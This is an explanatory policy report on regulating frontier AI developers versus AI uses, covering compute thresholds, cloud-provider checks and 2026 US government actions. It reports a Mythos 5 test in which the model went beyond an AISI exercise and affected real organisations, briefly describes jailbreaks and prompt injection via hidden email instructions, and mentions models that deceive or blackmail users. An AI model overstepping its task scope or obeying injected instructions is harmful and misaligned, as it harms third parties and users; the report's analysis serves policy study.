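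Epoch's figures end in 2025, before most of Anthropic's new contracts took effect, so we can't tell from them whether the hyperscalers' share has started to fall. The new suppliers also depend on a few companies higher up the supply chain. SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda all rent out Nvidia chips, and Broadcom's leases are for Google's. A developer can now choose among eight or more suppliers, but most of their chips still come from Nvidia, Google or Amazon. Some enforcement proposals would track frontier training through the companies that house the computers, and regulators would now need to include more than three companies to do so.

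## Why regulate the few developers rather than the many uses?

The developer decides what to train, how to test the finished model and when to release it, even if another company owns the chips. Laws such as California's SB 53 therefore place their duties on developers. The main alternative is use-based regulation, in which the rules depend on what people use an AI system for, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and apply mostly to deployers.

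### The argument for focusing on developers

The case for focusing on frontier developers has five premises:

1. The gravest new risks from AI appear first in the most capable models.
2. Only a few companies can build those models.
3. Regulators can identify those companies before they release a model.
4. Only those companies can test a model thoroughly and change it before anyone else uses it.
5. They can afford to do so.

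If all five are true, rules for a few companies can cover much of the most severe risk while leaving almost every other business alone. The conclusion applies only to severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so someone could accept it and still want separate rules for biased hiring software.

The counts from August 2026 support the claim that few companies can build the most capable models. Only about ten developers had a model within a year of the best. Regulators can also identify these developers early, as the EU's early-notice rule assumes, but only if the developers tell someone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that governments used to learn about a new model only when its developer announced it or chose to give notice. Identifying a developer also doesn't give a regulator power over it.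 Four of the ten are Chinese, and officials in Sacramento or Brussels have little influence over how those companies test a model at home.

Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of development costs, which is plausible for the leading developers. If testing and reporting cost a developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be about 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on computing for research and training in 2025. For Z.ai, at its rate of spending in the first half of that year, it would be about 5.5%. A fixed cost therefore takes up a larger share of smaller developers' spending and could protect the largest developers from competition.

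The other two claims need more evidence: that severe risks appear first in the most capable models, and that only the developer can deal with them.

### Severe risks at the frontier

The best recent evidence that dangerous abilities appear first in leading models comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws.

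In one experiment, Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Some engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to run code on someone else's computer and had a complete exploit by morning.

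A developer has an interest in making its model look powerful, so outside tests carry more weight. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. No earlier model had finished the attack, and the next best, Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

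AISI then tested a newer version, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that it succeeded in six of ten attempts on the company network and three of ten on an industrial control system. The company network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview can break into weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

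The claim that dangerous abilities appear first at the frontier holds well for writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The claim holds less clearly for finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may have searched harder. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, judged Mythos Preview's findings to be one minor flaw and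 four false alarms.

In a later incident, AISI asked Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Even so, harm can evidently occur during testing, when no deployer is involved.

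Both findings concern one developer's models and one field. They don't settle whether help with biological weapons will follow the same pattern.

### Why act before release?

In 2023, before any model had shown abilities like these, Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models differ from other software because of three problems, which they called unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

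The unexpected capabilities problem is that a model can develop a dangerous ability that nobody planned, and the developer may not notice. Tests can't cover every task, and a model can gain abilities after release. For example, asking it to reason step by step sometimes improves its answers considerably. A law that supervised only known users in sensitive sectors, such as hospitals and power companies, would do little about an ability that anyone with an account could use. Testing before release gives developers a chance to find such an ability while they still control every copy of the model.

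Such tests will miss some abilities. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that developers have learned a great deal about their models by first releasing them to small groups of users, who try things that developers don't think of. A model may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. They therefore want developers to keep monitoring a model after release and to repeat the risk assessment when they learn something important.

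The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model that is already available. Users have found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. An email might look harmless but contain text that tells the recipient's AI assistant to send out private data. Developers can block the attacks they know about, but people keep inventing new ones, and it is hard to design a safeguard for an ability that nobody knows the model has. The developer therefore has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough before release, when it can still hold the model back.

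The proliferation problem is that far more people can afford to run a dangerous model than to build one. A model's abilities can spread because its developer publishes the weights, a rival reproduces the model or someone steals it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Theft can happen before release, so security rules need to apply while the developer is still training the model. How long these early controls remain useful depends on how quickly other developers catch up.

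### Standards, visibility and compliance

To act before release, a regulator has to know what a careful developer would do and whether developers are doing it. Anderljung and colleagues propose three "building blocks" for this: safety standards, visibility for regulators and ways to make developers comply.

They want safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives to write the standards and update them often. At a minimum, a developer would assess its model for dangerous abilities, check how reliably the model does what people intend, and let outside experts test it. An ability would count as dangerous only if it made harm significantly more likely than without the model. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find in a library, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

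The results would determine how the developer could release the model. The white paper gives an example for each level of risk:

| Assessment | Example | Release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads research as well as a person but has no new ideas | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months |
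| Severe risk, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would evade them | Strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identity |
| Severe risk that safeguards can't reduce enough | An assistant that can design a new pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release |

Visibility means giving regulators the information they need. They can invite developers to disclose it, require reports, carry out audits and protect employees who report problems. Thieves and hostile governments would want details of a frontier model, so Anderljung and colleagues advise regulators to collect only the information they need and share it with few people.

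To ensure compliance, they start with voluntary certification but doubt it will be enough. A supervisory authority could publicise violations and impose fines. A stricter system would require a licence to release a frontier model, much as drug companies need approval to sell a drug. Governments might also require a licence to develop one, because a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, before releasing it. There are precedents for this, such as the special certificate the United States requires for testing experimental aircraft.

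The white paper recommends licensing only for the most dangerous activities, when there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules seem inadequate. It warns that early rules might write poor testing methods into law or burden safety research. It suggests that governments could begin with standards and ways for regulators to see what developers are doing. California's SB 53 roughly follows that order, since it requires published safety frameworks but no licences.

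### The regulator's workload

Belfield argues that frontier rules could focus on five to ten companies worldwide, each starting a frontier training run only once or twice a year. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which proposes basing the rules on the company rather than the model, counts five to ten such companies in the United States alone. Releases have become more frequent since then. Anthropic alone released at least four major models between April and November 2026.

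Suppose that five developers each release four major models a year, and that a thorough review of each model takes ten people three months. The regulator would need

5 × 4 × 10 × 0.25 = 50 full-time reviewers

With ten developers it would need 100. Now suppose that a use-based law covers 20,000 companies, each with three AI systems to review, and that one person can review a system in a week. With 48 working weeks in a year, the regulator would need

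20,000 × 3 ÷ 48 = 1,250 full-time reviewers

These numbers are invented, and the comparison is a little unfair to use-based rules. Regulators rarely inspect everything, and if they checked one system in fifty, 25 reviewers would be enough. Many regulators also already visit the companies they would be checking, so a banking supervisor could look at a lender's AI while examining its loans. Reviewing frontier models, by contrast, takes rare skills for which AI companies pay very well.

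Checking a sample of companies is sensible when each mistake does limited harm and the chance of a penalty makes the others careful. It is a poor way to guard against a danger like an engineered pandemic, where missing one case could be disastrous. The small number of frontier developers matters mainly because it lets a regulator examine every major model they release.

### The case for regulating uses

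California governor Gavin Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024 is the best-known rejection of a law aimed at frontier developers. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled.

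Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

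There is good evidence that small models can be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. A compute threshold for frontier models would not cover such a system.

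Another example supports Newsom only partly. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A rule that covered OpenAI as a company, rather than models above a certain size, would have included it.

Newsom supported some rules for developers. He wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but relies mainly on transparency. He evidently accepted size as a trigger for lighter duties.

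The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), that most uses of a model cannot be judged safe or unsafe without knowing the context. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to stop it from writing any emails.

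They apply the same reasoning to biology. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that was sure never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Disinformation is similar, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context later. They think the main defences belong where the attack takes place. For example, email filters stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They say their argument doesn't apply to a few outputs that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and that it is weaker for accidents and bias than for deliberate misuse.

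If harm depends on context, the regulators who know that context seem best placed to prevent it. In 2022 the UK government took this approach, deciding to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the government relied on existing regulators and asked them to prefer guidance to new legal duties. The government had already warned that these regulators might contradict one another or impose overlapping rules. The Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research centre, found that the regulators lacked expertise, coordination and money.

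By February 2024 the British government had accepted that highly capable general-purpose models might need binding rules. The Labour Party promised such rules for a "handful of companies" before it won that year's election, but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. Britain's regulators received guidance and some extra funding but few new powers, so the country's experience is only a partial test of use-based regulation. Still, it suggests that regulators who know their sector well also need enough staff who understand AI.

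### Resilience instead of restriction

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan take the argument further and oppose relying on restrictions on what AI companies can release. They argue that such restrictions act on predicted harm and limit companies and ordinary customers to stop a few criminals. The restrictions are also fragile because they depend on a single point of control. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI models are widely known, and one discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions.

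They would rather spend money on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* had already proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Defending against cyberattacks would include paying people who report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and small government agencies test their defences. Defending against biological weapons would include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against attacks made with any AI model, or with no AI at all.

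Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that acting on a few companies is easier. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US government has done little of this so far. They also consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare if done well. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists transparency and auditing among the ideas both sides of the debate support. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore disagree with Anderljung and colleagues mostly about licences and bans on release, and much less about giving regulators visibility.

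The phishing example is a convincing argument against relying on a model's refusals. But a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also choose its customers and look for suspicious patterns across hundreds of requests from one account. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that finding such patterns is far easier than judging each request as it arrives, and they want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Mythos Preview, for example, may be unable to tell whether an exploit is for an attacker or for someone testing a defence, but Anthropic could give defenders access first.

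### Burdens on users and flaws they cannot fix

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based regulation can be a heavier burden than regulating developers because it covers many more companies, although its supporters often say it leaves developers free to innovate. They examine House Bill 1709, which the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments. This duty would have applied whenever an AI system made a decision that could materially affect someone's access to things such as jobs, loans, insurance or education.

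The bill defined a decision broadly enough to include small steps toward the final one. When an employer advertises a job on social media, the site's algorithm selects who sees the advertisement, so the employer might have needed an impact assessment to post it. Using a chatbot to draft the job description might have required one too. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, which the bill would probably have exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

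Such costs can also affect developers, because companies that expect paperwork may not buy their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such rules would shift decisions about AI to senior managers, although new technologies usually spread faster when many employees can experiment. These are mostly criticisms of one badly drafted bill. A narrower law that covered only final decisions, such as whom to hire or insure, would avoid much of the burden.

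Their other objection, which applies to any use-based law, is that some dangerous properties get into a model during training, and a deployer usually can't detect or remove them. A model might deceive or try to blackmail the people who use it, and it makes little sense to give the likely victims the legal duty to prevent this. A hospital that uses a model through an API can limit the data it gives the model, have staff check the answers, or stop using the model, but it can't retrain the model because it has no access to the weights.

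Open-weight models weaken the claim that only the developer can test and change a model. A deployer that downloads the weights can examine and fine-tune them if it has the skill. But someone who wants to remove the safeguards can do the same, and only the developer can act before other people have copies.

### Which harms each approach reaches

Bias in hiring is an example of a harm that developers can't address alone. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose applicants for interviews, and it picks 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 equally qualified women. The employer can find this in its own records and stop using the tool. The developer may have tested the model on sample applications, but it doesn't know which jobs the employer is filling or who applied. A rule for employers therefore addresses the harm most directly. But if a thousand employers use the same model, one correction by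 the developer could help all of them.

Regulating uses works less well against someone seeking help with a biological weapon, who won't register as a deployer, write an impact assessment or answer to a sector regulator. The developer can test whether the model can give such help, restrict access and watch for suspicious requests. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen what people buy. Anderljung and colleagues support this screening, as do Kapoor and Narayanan.

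| Harm | What the frontier developer can do | What others can do | Rules that reach it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Test for common biases and warn customers | Employers can check results for real applicants | Use-based |
| Help with a biological weapon | Test before release, restrict access, watch for misuse | DNA companies can screen orders | Developer rules, plus screening |
| Large cyberattacks | Delay wide release and let defenders use the model first | Software makers and their customers can fix flaws quickly | Both |
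| Phishing | Close accounts that show a pattern of misuse | Email services can filter messages | Mostly defences outside the model |
| A model that deceives its users | Look for the behavior and retrain the model | Deployers can limit the model's access to data and tools | Developer rules |
| A specialised model that finds toxic compounds | Usually nothing, since another company or laboratory built it | Its own developer can control access | A separate law |

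The two approaches can work together because they place duties on different companies for different harms. Anderljung and colleagues describe frontier rules as one part of a wider set of policies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on uses may be necessary. Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle that could help divide these duties by assigning each to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Under that principle, the employer would usually have to check hiring results, and the developer would have to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

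EU law already regulates both developers and uses. The AI Act initially focused on how people use AI, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. The developer's duty to inform downstream companies connects the two parts, because an employer or hospital can't check for a weakness it doesn't know about. Developers also need information from those who use their models. If several hospitals notice the same dangerous error, the developer can correct the model only if one of them reports it.

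## Could cloud providers help enforce the rules?

Regulators learn most of what they know about a frontier model from its developer, including the training compute figures that determine which rules apply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers, which rent out the chips, do some of the checking. It compares them to banks. Governments require banks to identify their customers, keep records, ask about suspicious transactions and sometimes block them, rather than inspecting every payment for signs of money laundering themselves. Cloud providers could do the same for customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model. There are far fewer companies that can supply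 that many chips than there are banks. Developers would keep their own legal duties.

### Why computing power is easier to control than data or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies make the chips.

Large clusters are detectable because they need a lot of power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite images usually reveal a data centre of that size, but they can't show what the chips are doing, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

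Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can stop others from using them. But anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, whereas nobody has a good way to measure a research team's talent. The chip supply chain is also very concentrated. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

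These advantages matter only while frontier models need large numbers of chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training methods keep improving and that developers may learn to split training across many sites. But as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the leading developers will probably still need the largest clusters.

### What a provider can and cannot see

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers: securing models and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing the rules. How well a provider could perform each role depends largely on the information it has.

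| Information | What it can show | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Who the customer claims to be | Yes, but some of it may be false |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes, for billing |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one task, and probably what kind | Usually, for maintenance |
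| How busy each chip is | A closer estimate of the compute actually used | Some providers do |
| Code, training data, model settings | Which model it is and how the developer trained and tested it | No, by design |

Cloud providers already guard their buildings, update the software built into their hardware and run firewalls, none of which requires reading customers' data. The customer decides which of its staff can access the model's weights, so a provider may not notice careless access rules. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not government-backed hackers. They suggest stricter security standards for data centres capable of training frontier models.

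**Record keeping** is the easiest role, because providers already bill customers for each hour of chip use. The records could show that a company rented 30,000 chips for three months, but not what it did with them. After a serious incident, investigators could use the records to trace who was responsible. Providers would keep most of the details themselves and hand them over only when the law required it.

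Few customers rent enough chips for frontier training, so it is practical for a provider to investigate who really owns each customer, as banks do with high-risk clients. It is harder to work out what a customer is doing with the chips, but training a large model usually keeps thousands of them steadily busy and exchanging data in regular patterns. In one study, software that learned such patterns from a collection of more than 3,000 workloads classified AI work with 95% accuracy.

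That accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six alerts would be false. Real data centres also vary more than those in the research. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, and following up when the software's result is uncertain.

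A cloud provider can't tell from any of this which data a developer trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. California's large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, for example, but a provider could confirm little in them beyond the amount of compute.

A cloud provider can easily suspend an account, reduce the number of chips a customer can use or refuse to start a large job until the customer shows that it has notified the government. But it can't pick out one dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data. Suspending a whole account could also cut off businesses that use the developer's other models, so regulators would probably hesitate to order it. Sastry and colleagues would leave such decisions to regulators because providers earn more by granting access than by refusing it.

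### How many chips does it take to reach 10²⁶ FLOP?

A provider can estimate a customer's compute from four numbers:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work actually achieves. The earlier estimate for Birch, the imaginary start-up, assumed H100s with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation. On the same assumptions, a developer that wanted to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would need

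10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 32,000 chips

It would need about 96,000 chips to finish in 30 days and 16,000 to finish in 180.

Heim and colleagues arrive at a much higher figure, about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Their lower utilisation would raise the estimate above only to about 38,000. Most of the difference comes from the chip speed, which their figures imply is about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Reasonable assumptions can therefore give answers that differ by almost a factor of two.

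A provider that doesn't know a customer's utilisation can assume 100%, which gives the most compute the customer could have used. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 13,000 H100s, or half as many if the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips do about twice as fast. The provider could therefore rule out nearly all its customers from billing records alone. It would need to look more closely at a customer with 40,000 chips, because the customer might have trained one very large model, trained a dozen small ones or spent the time answering users' questions.

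### What the United States tried

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners of large computing clusters to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second.

About 100,000 H100s would reach that peak at the speed assumed above. A cluster just below it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40% utilisation. The developer would have had to report the run, but the government would have had no report from the cluster's owner to compare with the developer's.

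The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and major developers and compute providers answered it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The department's September proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), would have required companies to report every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year.

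President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the reporting rule as proposed but never finalised. Ansari still thinks the order showed that governments can run this kind of reporting. The evidence is thin, because the government completed only the initial survey and, as Ansari acknowledges, nobody tested whether companies with a reason to mislead would report accurately.

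The proposal to identify cloud customers is older and began as a response to hacking. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to disguise where their attacks came from, so in January 2021, at the end of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign customers. Three years later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024). It would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The government could also order providers to restrict accounts linked to hacking.

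Cloud companies and others had already objected that the checks would be expensive, that skilled hackers would get past them and that foreign customers might move to non-American clouds. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition asked that providers be able to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. That would have made the rule cheaper to follow but brought back the reliance on self-reporting that the bank model is supposed to reduce.

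The consultation closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the government as processing the responses. The part on AI training lost its basis when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but the identity checks also rest on the 2021 order. Even if fully adopted, the rule would have done little to check the developers that the state laws cover, because OpenAI, Anthropic and their main American rivals are not foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend identification to domestic customers, but only those using enough compute for frontier training.

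Export controls give companies a narrower incentive to ask customers how they will use chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a company may need a licence to export chips if it knows they will be used to train AI models, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Heim and colleagues expect few privacy problems for individuals, because their scheme would cover only a small number of companies, whose training runs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The proposed American rule is much broader and would apply to a foreign student renting one server as well as to a foreign AI company. It could also conflict with European privacy law. The EU's top court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. To avoid a conflict, American providers could report on a European customer to that customer's own government.

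Commercial secrecy is a harder problem for frontier developers. A rival that learned how much compute went into a model could roughly estimate the cost of matching it. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding this information about every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies, and that its staff might later take jobs with a competitor of a company they had overseen. They also worry that governments could misuse control over computing to suppress dissent or favour powerful companies.

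As one safeguard, providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Another safeguard is confidential computing. Some chips, including the H100, can run code in a protected area and produce a signed statement about what ran there. A developer might use this to prove, without showing anyone the model, that it had carried out a safety test. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested the method in commercial use. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips are further from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of them into use.

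### Would it work in the cloud market of 2026?

Heim and colleagues' scheme works best when the cloud provider is independent of the developer. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI belong to companies with many of their own chips, and together they had 52% of the five leading developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025. For roughly half of that capacity, a company would mostly be checking itself. Heim and colleagues foresaw this and suggested direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Those measures could work, but they would leave regulators with more to inspect themselves, and reducing that work is one of the main reasons to use cloud providers.

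OpenAI and Anthropic now rent computing power from many companies at once, so each provider sees only its own part of the work and none can calculate the total computing power used. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers exchange information securely, although competition law may limit what rivals can tell one another. It might be simpler for each provider to report its figures to a regulator that could add them up and keep them secret.

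A regulator would learn little about the largest customers from even an accurate total, because they have enough chips to pass 10²⁶ operations within days and use many of those chips to answer users. To check a reported figure for one model, the regulator would have to separate that model's training from the customer's other computing. This has probably become harder as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers during training, so the work partly resembles serving users.

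Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI rent computing to Anthropic and also build their own AI models, whereas banks seldom compete with their customers. A provider might overlook a violation because it has invested in the customer or earns a lot from it. If the customer is also a rival, the provider might study its training runs more closely than the law requires or suspend them too quickly. Heim and colleagues recommend rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, along with spot checks and perhaps licences for providers. Banks already work under similar supervision. Cloud computing remains largely unregulated, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Analysis Outlines Solutions to Fix Lack of Competition*, although providers have some duties, such as protecting personal data.

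When a developer leases chips from investors and another company runs the building, a law would also have to specify who keeps the records. The company that runs the building may know little more than how much electricity the chips use.

Cloud records could help regulators more by revealing developers they don't know about than by confirming that known ones, such as OpenAI, train frontier models. A company like Birch, with few customers and little revenue, could train a frontier model before any official had heard of it. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days it would need about 32,000 H100s, and the provider that rented them out would notice. Checking cloud records would work only in countries that took part, and a developer could move its training elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates countries' rules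 against money laundering. They concede that governments agree less about the risks of AI than about organised crime, and some may prefer to attract developers with lighter rules.

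## What powers have governments used or proposed over these developers?

The United States never finished its plans for cloud providers, and in 2026 it dealt with the developers directly. Without any new law, it made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. The EU now has similar formal powers, and members of Congress have proposed several versions of such powers.

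### An executive order on early access

The Trump administration opposed most regulation of AI models during its first year, but its position shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In early May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

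On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the category of "covered frontier models". The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify. It also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer for the model.

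The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have created one this way anyway, because it would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

Within days, officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was evidently not complete, since CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was public in July.

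### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality.

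The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

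The US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling every model that has one would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order.

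A second letter on June 26 let certain trusted partners use the models again. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against cyber misuse, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and the government never published anything about the affair in the Federal Register, its official journal.

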